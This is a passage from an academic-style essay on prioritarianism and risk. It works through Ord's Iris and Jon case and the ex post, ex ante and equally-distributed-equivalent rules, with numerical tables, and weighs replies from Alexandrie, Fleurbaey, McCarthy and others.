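With the square root, 70 for one child and 30 for the other is as good as about 47.9 each, while 60 and 39 is as good as about 48.9 each, so the city comes out better in the anticorrelated case. In the correlated case the children are always equally well off, so the equivalent is the level they share. It averages 49.5 for the city and 50 for the suburb, so the suburb comes out better. The suburb also comes out better for Cathy on her own, for the same reason.

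This rule can rank final outcomes exactly as a prioritarian would, but it treats risk differently, applying extra caution only when people end up unequal. Otsuka and Voorhoeve count this in its favour, but it violates separability, which means that a person whom the choice does not affect can reverse the verdict. If Cathy's case also includes a stranger who has 50 whatever her family does, then with the square root the city scores about 49.6 and the suburb about 49.5, so the parent should move to the city after all. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can say that a parent may disregard strangers, but then the right choice for Cathy depends on whom her parent may ignore.

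The rule also fails to distinguish the two versions of Denise and Edmund's case, since the final inequalities are the same in both. Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore extended it to also count inequality in people's expectations, which gives egalitarians a hybrid view to match Parfit's. They accepted that a prioritarian could also get all these cases right by following Andrew Williams, who applies priority weights only when people's claims compete. Such a prioritarian gives up separability too.

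### Other defences

Some defenders of prioritarianism have stood by its verdict about one person. Porter (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) finds nothing counterintuitive about sparing someone the risk of a life spent mostly in bed, even if this somewhat lowers their expected well-being. He compares a prudential justification to offering a murderer who deserves ten years in prison an even chance of fifteen years or freedom. The gamble might be good for the murderer, but a retributivist would not think this made it just.

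In *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, Algander and Reisner (2016) argue that Otsuka and Voorhoeve beg the question by assuming that morality must follow prudence when only one person's well-being is at stake, which prioritarians deny. This is a fair objection to treating the argument as a proof, but a view's implications about a case can still count against it.

Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, suggest that prioritarians can also value autonomy, which gives them a reason to give one person what that person would choose. If we know nothing of the child's preferences or values, this reason no longer applies, but we also lose the basis for the well-being figures, unless some things are good for people whatever their attitudes.

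Shlomi Segall argued in *In defense of priority (and equality)* that prioritarians can escape Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, but that if they do, they can no longer use the levelling down objection against egalitarians. Prioritarians who use it criticize egalitarians for seeing something good in a change that benefits nobody, but are themselves willing to choose a prospect that is expectably better for nobody.

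Even so, egalitarians have little reason to dislike the choices prioritarians make in these cases. When prioritarians go against everyone's expected interests, they never favour the option with more inequality between the people affected. Cathy is the only person affected in her case, the two children with a shared fate are always equal, and when the children have opposite fates, the city narrows the gap between them. Prioritarians accept greater inequality if Denise's possible gain is large enough to outweigh Edmund's possible loss, but then the expected total rises and Denise has better prospects.

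## Ord's case of 2015 and the reply that accepts its verdict

Ord found a case in which prioritarians go against everyone's expected interests and also favour more inequality. Two people, Iris and Jon, face a choice between a risky option and a safe one. Under the risky option, both end up at 4 if a fair coin lands heads and at 100 if it lands tails. Under the safe option, Iris has 36 and Jon has 49 either way.

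| | Risky option, heads | Risky option, tails | Risky option, expectation | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 52 | 36 |
| Jon | 4 | 100 | 52 | 49 |
| Total | 8 | 200 | 104 | 85 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 20 | 12 | 13 |

Iris expects 16 units more from the risky option than from the safe one, and Jon expects 3 more. The risky option also gives them equal expectations and equal outcomes, whereas the safe option always leaves Jon 13 units above Iris. An ex post prioritarian who values well-being by its square root must still choose the safe option, which scores 13 to the risky option's 12.

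The safe option gives the two people 77 more units in total than the risky option if the coin lands heads, and 115 fewer if it lands tails. But the units gained on heads are at the bottom of the scale, where they add 9 to the sum of square roots, while the units lost on tails are nearer the top, where they subtract only 7.

Ord concluded that "there is little to recommend such acts". But the safe option does have an advantage, since it rules out the outcome in which both people have very bad lives. Although it lowers the expected total of well-being, it raises the actual total on heads from 8 to 85. The question is whether avoiding that outcome justifies losing so much expected well-being when the result is also less equal.

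In the case of Carlie and Dave, prioritarians could appeal to state dominance. Here the safe option is better on heads and the risky option is better on tails, so state dominance does not apply. The verdict depends on how the ex post rule weighs one state against the other.

### Why Ord thinks this is worse than a breach of ex ante Pareto

Gustav Alexandrie's *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (2023) quotes Ord's reason, which is that many prioritarians already preferred more equal distributions before they encountered the argument for priority. They saw prioritarianism as a way to explain that preference without supporting levelling down. These prioritarians may be able to accept the case of Carlie and Dave, who each give up one unit of expected well-being and are certain to end up equal. They may find it harder to accept the case of Iris, who gives up 16 units and ends up below Jon.

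Alexandrie turns the intuition behind the case into a principle, Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism. It says that one prospect is better than another if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone has higher expected well-being under it.
- It is certain to leave everyone equally well off, while the other prospect is certain to leave people unequal.
- Everyone's expected well-being is the same under it, while under the other prospect some people can expect more than others.

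This principle is weaker than ex ante Pareto, which needs only the first condition, so it is harder to reject. It compares perfect equality with inequality, so we can apply it without settling how to measure inequality. Alexandrie chose the name for its similarity to non-antiegalitarianism, a principle in population ethics.

Without the coin, every prioritarian agrees with the principle. An outcome in which everyone is equally well off always scores higher than an unequal outcome with a smaller total, whatever the priority function. With the square root, for example, giving Iris and Jon 52 each for certain scores about 14.4, while giving Iris 36 and Jon 49 scores 13. A prioritarian who chooses the safe option in Ord's case would therefore reverse that choice if the risky option gave Iris and Jon their expected well-being for certain.

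Ex ante prioritarians apply the square root to the expectations themselves, so they choose the risky option by the same margin, 14.4 to 13, and Ord does not direct the case against them. He concentrates on the ex post rule because it "coheres best with standard approaches to decision theory". Alexandrie takes "standard approaches" to mean expected utility theory, on which we rank prospects by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes.

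### Other priority functions

The case does not depend on the square root. Ord's notes adapt it to a base-2 logarithm by replacing the levels 4, 36, 49 and 100 with 1, 4, 8 and 16, whose logarithms are 0, 2, 3 and 4. The risky option then scores 0 or 8, for an average of 4, and the safe option scores 5. Each person's expected level is 8.5 under the risky option, while the safe option gives one of them 4 and the other 8.

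The same note gives a recipe for any priority function. Let a and d be the low and high results of the gamble, and let b and c be the two safe levels, with a < b < c < d. Ord requires two things of them:

b + c < a + d

f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(d)

The first inequality means that the safe option has the smaller expected total, and the second means that it has the higher ex post score. To find suitable levels, Ord places b a third of the way from a to d and c two thirds of the way, then lowers both by a small amount ε. The closer f is to a straight line, the smaller ε has to be.

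These conditions are not enough to reproduce the case in the table. With a = 4 and d = 100, the recipe puts b just below 36 and c just below 68. The safe option would then be better for Jon, because it gives him almost 68 for certain, while his expectation from the gamble is 52. A larger ε does not solve this if f is the square root. To bring Jon below 52, we must lower both levels by more than 16, which puts Iris below 20. The safe option then scores less than 11.7, which is lower than the gamble's score.

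The recipe does work if Iris and Jon swap levels depending on the coin, so that each has an even chance of b or c. Each then expects slightly less than 52 and would do better to take the gamble. But their expectations are equal, so the safe option creates inequality only in the final outcome. This result is weaker than the one in the table, where Gustafsson notes that inequality increases both ex ante and ex post. It also falls outside Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism, which requires the prospect that leaves people unequal to give them unequal expectations too.

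A different choice of levels gives the stronger result for every f. Both safe levels are set just below the midpoint of a and d, one slightly lower than the other. Because f is strictly concave, getting the midpoint for certain scores higher than an even chance of a or d. Two levels close enough to the midpoint also score higher, since f has no sudden jumps, even though both are below each person's expected level under the gamble. Alexandrie uses levels of this kind in a related proof and notes that the reasoning extends to larger groups.

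With 4 and 100, for example, safe levels of 50 and 51 score about 14.2, against 12 for the gamble. The square root also permits much larger sacrifices than Ord's numbers show. Safe levels of 24 and 51 narrowly beat the gamble, although they reduce the expected total from 104 to 75 and Iris's expectation by more than half.

Ord's objection is weaker against a prioritarian who gives the worse off only slight priority. Suppose that f(w) = w − w²/10,000, which is almost a straight line between 0 and 100. The gamble now ranks far above levels of 36 and 49. Levels of 51.8 and 51.9 rank above the gamble despite being worse in expectation for both people, but the two levels in any such pair can differ by only about half a unit. So every ex post prioritarian faces some case with Ord's structure, but how bad the case looks depends on how sharply f bends.

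### Caution and inequality

In Ord's case, the expected square root of an even chance of 4 or 100 is 6, which is also the square root of 36. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root is therefore indifferent between the risky option and a sure 36 for both people. The safe option gives Iris the same 36 and Jon 13 units more.

All of the loss in expected well-being comes from replacing the gamble with 36 each, which lowers each person's expected well-being by 16 units. This change does not affect inequality, because Iris and Jon are equal before and after it. A prioritarian accepts the loss out of aversion to risk. As Alexandrie explains, the concavity of f makes the ex post rule give priority to people in the worst outcomes as well as to the worst-off people within an outcome. The rule worked the same way in Carlie's case, which involved no one else.

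The inequality appears only when Jon gains 13 units and nobody else loses any. Suppose someone agrees that 36 each is as good as the gamble but thinks the safe option is worse than the gamble. This person has to say that Jon's gain makes things worse overall, and therefore that bringing him back down to 36 would be an improvement. That claim is much stronger than the usual egalitarian view that levelling down is better in one respect.

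Ord's case is therefore poor evidence that prioritarians have some attraction to inequality, but it does deprive them of a defence. A prioritarian could defend accepting lower expectations for Carlie and Dave on the grounds that this secured equality, but accepting them for Iris and Jon secures only safety.

Some of the safe option's appeal may come from doubts about Bernoulli's hypothesis. Many people would rather have a well-being of 36 for certain than an even chance of 4 or 100, and might choose the same for Iris for her own sake. But if the hypothesis is true, the gamble is as good for her as a sure 52. If we instead measure how good an option is for each person by the expected square root of their well-being, the two options are equally good for Iris and the safe one is better for Jon. The safe option is then not worse for anyone, so the premise of Ord's objection is false.

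### Adler and Holtug's reply

Like Rabinowicz, Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug accept in *Prioritarianism: A response to critics* (2019) that a prospect can be morally better even though everyone's expectations are lower. In a reply to Ord that Alexandrie quotes, they say that prioritarians "place no intrinsic moral weight on inequality", and that it is therefore unclear why Ord's result should bother prioritarians more than a breach of ex ante Pareto alone.

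Alexandrie considers two ways to understand this answer and rejects both. The first is that Adler and Holtug assume that supporters of a theory can disregard any counterexample that relies on a feature to which the theory gives no intrinsic weight, but this would excuse too much. Utilitarians prefer an outcome in which one person has slightly more than 2 units and another has nothing to an outcome in which each has 1. Critics object to this, and utilitarians can't answer them by saying that they don't care about distribution, because that is what the critics are objecting to. Utilitarians have instead argued for their position. Harsanyi, for example, argued that someone with an equal chance of being either person would expect more from the unequal outcome.

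One can also care about how people compare without thinking inequality bad in itself, as Lara Buchak does in *Relative priority* (2022). On her view, the good of the relatively worse off counts for more in the overall good. Her view is a rival to Adler and Holtug's, on which priority weights depend on absolute levels. But because one can hold a view like hers, Adler and Holtug cannot show that facts about distribution should trouble no one just by denying that inequality is intrinsically bad.

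Adler and Holtug may instead think that Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism begs the question against prioritarianism. Alexandrie answers that it can't on their own definition. They define prioritarianism by axioms for ranking outcomes, including Pigou-Dalton and separability, which don't determine how to rank prospects. At least one rule for prospects, EEDE prioritarianism, satisfies both the axioms and Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism. Someone can therefore accept Ord's intuition without having already rejected prioritarianism. Alexandrie grants that accepting the verdict is more plausible on David McCarthy's definition of prioritarianism, which includes a form of risk aversion.

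Alexandrie also thinks that many prioritarians would find Ord's result more troubling than a mere violation of ex ante Pareto, for the reason Ord gave. This seems true of people who adopted prioritarianism for its egalitarian verdicts, since an anti-egalitarian verdict weakens their reason for holding it.

Adler and Holtug have a better defence than either of those Alexandrie considers. A prioritarian who has already accepted 36 each in place of the gamble has accepted the only part of Ord's case that makes anyone's expectations worse. The rest of the case benefits Jon without making Iris worse off, and it would be odd for a prioritarian to find the case more troubling because of that benefit. This defence works only for someone who is already comfortable with choosing 36 each over the gamble. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, who would choose the gamble when people share the same fate, have no reason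 to accept the defence.

### Other people in the background

Prioritarians might also question whether the safe option produces more inequality. In 2012, before Ord's paper, Parfit supposed in his case of Tom and Ted that most other people were at 50, so that two people could be equal to each other but far from everyone else. We can likewise add to the case of Iris and Jon one bystander who has 50 whatever happens.

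| | Risky option, heads | Risky option, tails | Risky option, expectations | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Iris and Jon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gap between Iris and the bystander | 46 | 50 | 2 | 14 |
| Gap between Jon and the bystander | 46 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the gaps | 92 | 100 | 4 | 28 |

If inequality is measured by the sum of these gaps, the safe option now leads to a less unequal outcome whichever way the coin lands. With many equally well-off bystanders, this holds at any level between about 24 and 71, not just 50. An egalitarian who cares about final outcomes and imagines Iris and Jon as members of a larger society could therefore have a reason to choose the safe option.

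The inequality in expectations remains. Under the risky option, Iris and Jon can each expect 2 units more than the bystander, while under the safe option Iris can expect 14 fewer. Someone who thinks people should have equal prospects still has a reason to prefer the risky option.

Critics can also restore the original case by leaving no bystanders. Suppose the risky option puts everyone in the world at 4 or everyone at 100, depending on the coin, and the safe option puts half of them at 36 and half at 49. The ex post score is a sum over people, so each pair with one person from each half adds 12 to the score of the risky option and 13 to the score of the safe one, just as Iris and Jon do. The prioritarian must again choose the safe option, which is now more unequal than the risky one both in expectations and in final outcomes.

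The prioritarian's own reason for choosing the safe option cannot depend on bystanders. Prioritarians accept separability, so they would make the same choice if Iris and Jon were the only people alive.

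## Ways of avoiding the verdict, 2015 to 2026

Prioritarians who cannot accept the safe option for Iris and Jon can keep their ranking of final outcomes and change how they rank prospects. Ex ante prioritarianism and EEDE prioritarianism, a rule based on equally distributed equivalents, both favour the risky option. Alternatively, prioritarians can keep the ex post rule and deny that the safe option is worse for anyone.

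### Weighting expectations

Ex ante prioritarians never prefer an option that lowers everyone's expected well-being, so they choose the risky option. But their view violates state dominance, as in the case of Carlie and Dave.

Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (a 2009 working paper, published as a journal article in 2010) gives a larger-scale example. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Either way, well-being will be much worse distributed than it would have been without climate change. If each person's possible gain and loss cancel out, the change counts as harmless under an ex ante rule. But anyone using that rule would call the change a disaster once they learned which scenario was coming.

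Gustafsson argues that the ex ante rule also fails to protect people's expectations when a plan involves later choices. In his case, a fair coin determines which of two choices someone will face. The figures below fit his case if f is the square root.

| | Alice | Bob | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, equal outcome | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Heads, unequal outcome | 160 | 50 | 19.7 |
| Tails, equal outcome | 100 | 100 | 20 |
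| Tails, unequal outcome | 50 | 160 | 19.7 |

After the toss no risk remains, so every prioritarian who uses the square root chooses 100 each for Alice and Bob. But before the toss, Alice and Bob each expect 105 if the plan is always to choose the unequal outcome, and only 100 under the plan that ex ante prioritarians will follow. Ex ante prioritarians themselves then rank the unequal plan higher, by about 20.5 to 20.

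Gustafsson proves that such cases exist for every strictly concave f. He sees no good reason to accept ex ante Pareto for single choices but reject it for plans. One might reply that the better plan isn't available, because a prioritarian would abandon it after the toss. He answers that the prioritarian would abandon it only because of the rule, which is what we are assessing.

A resolute prioritarian could choose the best plan before the toss and stick to it. Gustafsson asks from what moment such a person should calculate expectations. If each agent calculates from their own first choice, the problem returns when Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, since neither chooses before the toss. If everyone calculates from the beginning of time, it is unclear what expectation to assign to people who might never have existed.

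His other objection seems to me more damaging. After heads, the resolute prioritarian raises Alice from 100 to 160 when they could have raised Bob from 50 to 100. By then nothing is uncertain, and with other figures the two benefits could be almost the same size. The resolute prioritarian therefore gives up priority for the worse off in the kind of choice that made the Priority View attractive.

Gustafsson's case does not reproduce Ord's, however, because the plan that lowers everyone's expectation also makes Alice and Bob equal. A prioritarian who makes a single choice after the toss, between outcomes that are certain, picks an unequal outcome over an equal one only if its total is larger. The resulting plan therefore cannot have a lower expected total than a plan that guarantees equality.

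Parfit's hybrid view is less effective at avoiding the verdict. If we average the ex post and ex ante scores, the risky option beats Ord's safe option by about 13.2 to 13. But a safe option that gives one person 38 and the other 50 narrowly beats the risky option, even though each person could expect 52 from the risky one.

### Changing the distance between outcomes

Ord concentrated on the ex post rule because it fits standard decision theory. Alexandrie points out that another prioritarian rule fits just as well. In expected utility theory, we assign a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and rank prospects by the expected value of these numbers. The prioritarian ranking of outcomes determines the order of the numbers but not how far apart they should be.

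| Outcome for Iris and Jon | Sum of square roots | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 and 49 | 13 | 42.25 |
| 100 and 100 | 20 | 100 |

Both columns put the outcomes in the same order, but they rank the safe and risky options differently. The risky option, an even chance of the top or bottom row, averages 12 if we use the sums, which is less than the safe option's 13. If we use the equivalents, it averages 52, which is more than the safe option's 42.25.

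EEDE prioritarians use the equivalents. Their general formula is:

value = Σₛ p(s) × f⁻¹( (1/N) × Σᵢ f(wᵢ(s)) )

Here f⁻¹ reverses f, so if f is the square root, f⁻¹ squares the average. Otsuka and Voorhoeve proposed this calculation as an egalitarian rule.

Alexandrie proves that this rule satisfies Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism for every f. If a prospect always leaves everyone equal, its score is the expectation that everyone shares. When this is higher than each person's expectation under an unequal prospect, it is also higher than the average of those expectations. Because f is strictly concave, the equivalent of an unequal outcome is below the average well-being in that outcome. In Ord's case, the risky option scores 52, average well-being under the safe option is 42.5, and inequality lowers the safe option's score to 42.25.

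The rule still favours giving Carlie and Dave 49 each, because their gamble is equivalent to only 45. This combination should suit the prioritarians Ord had in mind, who will give up some expected well-being for equality but not for inequality.

Fleurbaey argues for rules of this kind from three requirements: respect state dominance, prefer a risk-free outcome that is better for everyone, and follow people's expectations when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. He shows that any rule meeting all three must favour the prospect with the higher expected equivalent. The third requirement rules out the ex post prioritarian's caution in Ord's case. One might defend that caution as a way to avoid a catastrophe for everyone. Fleurbaey suspects this defence appeals to us because a catastrophe might prevent later generations from existing, but his model already includes everyone who matters.

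He also explains why he follows people's expectations here but not in Carlie and Dave's case. An observer who knows that one of them will end up at 80 and the other at 20 knows everything about the final distribution except who gets which. Respecting their shared preference for the gamble would mean respecting a preference that one of them would no longer hold after learning the result. When people share the same fate, the observer doesn't know the final distribution in advance.

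The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the three rules on the assumption that Bernoulli's hypothesis is true.

| | Expected utility theory | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Separability for prospects | Choice in Ord's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Safe |
| Ex ante | No | No | Yes | Yes | Risky |
| EEDE | Yes | Yes | Only if everyone shares the same fate | No | Risky |

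### The cost in separability

Suppose one person can have a well-being of 40 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 100, while another person's well-being is fixed. If EEDE prioritarians use the square root to transform well-being, they choose the gamble when the other person is at 0, because they value it at 13 and the sure 40 at 10. When the other person is at 400, they choose the sure 40, which they value at about 173.2, over the gamble, at 173. Their choice therefore depends on the well-being of someone it doesn't affect, who may live on another planet.

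Adding bystanders can even bring back the verdict the rule was supposed to avoid. If we add three people who have 50 whatever happens to Iris and Jon, the safe option scores about 46.8 and the risky option about 46.7. An egalitarian might welcome this, since the gamble would leave Iris and Jon far below or far above everyone else. The verdict is also consistent with Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism, which applies only when one option makes everyone equal. But someone who saw little reason to choose the safe option for Iris and Jon alone may wonder why adding three strangers should change that.

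Fleurbaey recognized that the people whose well-being is truly free of risk are the dead, and that it seems wrong for how well they lived to affect which risks we take now. We could count only present and future people, but then the ranking of the same prospects could change as people die, which he considers a deep failure of rationality.

He also shows that the difficulty goes beyond this one rule. Suppose we should follow people's expectations whenever some of them share a risk and nobody else is affected. Then consider three options for Ann and Bob:

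| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ann gambles alone | 81 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Both share a gamble | 59 | 19 | 59 | 19 |

Ann's gamble is better than not gambling, because it raises her expectation to 41 and does not affect Bob. Not gambling is better than the shared gamble, which lowers both expectations to 39, so Ann's gamble is better than the shared one. But if outcomes are ranked by the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, the shared gamble has the better outcome on heads, by 15.36 to 15.32, and on tails, by 8.7 to 7.3. State dominance therefore makes the shared gamble better. Fleurbaey proves that only a utilitarian ranking, possibly with different weights for different people, can avoid such contradictions.

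A weaker kind of independence is possible. According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), an EEDE rule can ignore the well-being of the dead only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. A rule of that form can be averse to inequality only if there is a limit on how high or low well-being can be. With the logarithm, for example, the equivalent is a geometric mean, so a dead person's fixed, positive level multiplies every option's score by the same factor and cannot affect the ranking. But the number of dead people still matters. For one person alone, the rule ranks the even chance of 4 or 100 above a sure 40, and including one dead person in the calculation reverses that ranking.

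### Whether the EEDE rule is prioritarian

EEDE prioritarianism counts as prioritarian on the usual definition, which concerns only the ranking of final outcomes. David McCarthy, in *The Priority View* (2017), proposes a definition that excludes it. He doubts that we have reliable intuitions about moving units of well-being between people when it is unclear what fixes the size of a unit. He therefore defines the view by three principles about risk:

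- **Anteriority:** two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of well-being under both.
- **Two-Stage Anonymity:** swapping people's positions in some of the possible outcomes makes no difference to how good a prospect is.
- **The Priority Principle:** among equal outcomes, higher levels are better. And if a sure level is exactly as good for each person as an even chance of a higher or lower one, giving everyone the sure level is better than having everyone share the gamble.

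McCarthy supports Anteriority with a case from Roger Myerson. In the first prospect, a coin toss puts two people both at 0 or both at 1. In the second, the coin decides which person gets 0 and which gets 1. Each person has an even chance of 0 or 1 in both prospects. Egalitarians prefer the first, but McCarthy thinks prioritarians should be indifferent, because Parfit held that it does not matter how well off people are relative to one another. Ex post and ex ante prioritarians are indifferent. EEDE prioritarians who use the square root prefer the first prospect, which they value at 0.5, to the second, which they value at 0.25.

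Alexandrie proves that, given mild assumptions, anyone who accepts Anteriority and the prioritarian ranking of outcomes must reject Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism. Suppose a fair coin toss gives two people either 0 each or 2 each. By Anteriority, this gamble is as good as a toss that gives one of them 0 and the other 2. Since it doesn't matter who gets which, that second toss is as good as 0 and 2 for certain. Prioritarians rank 1 each above 0 and 2, so they must also rank some slightly lower, unequal levels above 0 and 2, such as 0.9 and 0.8 if f is the square root. They must therefore prefer 0.9 and 0.8 to the first gamble, although that gamble gives both people a higher expectation and always leaves them equal.

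The Priority Principle leads to the same conclusion more directly. It ranks giving each person a level of 1 for sure above the shared gamble. If the ranking has no sudden jumps, some slightly lower and unequal levels must also rank above the gamble.

Alexandrie replies that neither Anteriority nor the Priority Principle is essential to prioritarianism, since Parfit's lecture did not discuss risk. He also cites Fleurbaey's observation that if the two people in Myerson's case share the same fate, there is a chance that neither ends up badly off, which might matter even to someone who never compares people. But there is an equal chance that both end up badly off, so this is a reason to prefer a shared fate only if gaining the first chance matters more than avoiding the second.

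The label matters less than whether Parfit's comparison with breathing at altitude still holds. EEDE prioritarians can apply it to final outcomes but not to risks, where the right choice for one person can depend on how well off a stranger is. Ex ante prioritarianism also fails McCarthy's test, because it favours tossing a coin for a prize over giving it to someone outright, which violates Two-Stage Anonymity. McCarthy thinks he introduced the name "ex ante prioritarianism", but he now considers it a serious mistake because he sees the view as a form of egalitarianism.

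On McCarthy's definition, prioritarians must defend their caution about risk. The best defence he can find is that a chance of gain compensates a person for a risk of loss beforehand, but if the loss occurs, the missed gain does nothing to improve the person's life. Morality might therefore require more caution than prudence does. McCarthy rejects this argument because, although we may describe a good gamble as one that compensates for its risks, this does not show that compensation makes it good. He concludes that the priority view is false.

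### Denying that the safe option is worse for anyone

Prioritarians can avoid Ord's objection without changing their choice if they reject Bernoulli's hypothesis. If each person's interests depend on the expected square root of their well-being, the safe option is worse for nobody. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the function for personal prospects is also f, the ex post rule satisfies all four principles in the table comparing the rules. Utilitarians who maximize total expected well-being then violate ex ante Pareto instead.

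The two functions have to match exactly. Suppose we value a prospect for a person by raising each possible level of well-being to the power of 0.75 and then taking the expectation, which implies less caution than using the square root. An even chance of 4 or 100 is then as good for each person as a sure 44.5. A sure 37 for one person and a sure 44 for the other are therefore worse for both than the gamble, but an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root still prefers the sure levels, because their square roots add up to 12.7, while the expected sum for the gamble is 12.

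A mismatch in the other direction also causes trouble. If the logarithm is right for personal prospects, an even chance of 4 or 100 is worth only 20 to Iris, and an even chance of 5 or 101 is worth about 22.5 to Jon. A sure 25 each would be better for both of them and leave them equal, but the same prioritarian would choose the gambles. The gambles do raise the expected total in this case.

Rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis also weakens the case for the EEDE rule. If the expected square root of well-being is the right measure of how good a gamble is for each person, a shared gamble between 4 and 100 is worse for everyone than a sure 40, but EEDE prioritarians choose the gamble. Their rule matches people's interests in shared risks only if those interests depend on expected well-being.

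It is also unclear how much priority for the worse off remains if the match is exact. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Hilary Greaves (2015) distinguishes two theories called prioritarianism. Primitivist prioritarians apply f to a basic notion of how much well-being a person has. Technical prioritarians apply it to von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a scale constructed from comparisons between gambles so that the prospect with higher expected utility is always better for the person. Greaves argues that the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support the Technical theory.

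Technical prioritarians can't avoid the verdict by rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis, because it is true of their scale by construction. Primitivists can, if amounts of well-being have a meaning independent of gambles. McCarthy allows that these amounts might have such a meaning, since we can also compare the sizes of benefits directly. He cites evidence that measures based on strength of preference can differ from those based on choices between gambles.

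But if the functions match exactly, the prioritarian sum is also a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. A utilitarian who uses those utilities would always make the same choices as the prioritarian, including choosing the safe option for Iris and Jon. They would disagree only about whether a step from 4 to 36 is a larger benefit than a step from 68 to 100, or an equal benefit that matters more. How cautious Iris should be for her own sake would also determine how much priority she has over Jon, although Rabinowicz had insisted that moral weights have no place in prudence.

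The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nils Holtug's factualism as judging an act by its actual outcome. On this view, the safe option is better for both people if the coin lands heads and worse for both if it lands tails. Someone choosing before the toss still needs a decision procedure, and if the best one is to maximize expected prioritarian value, they would still choose the safe option.
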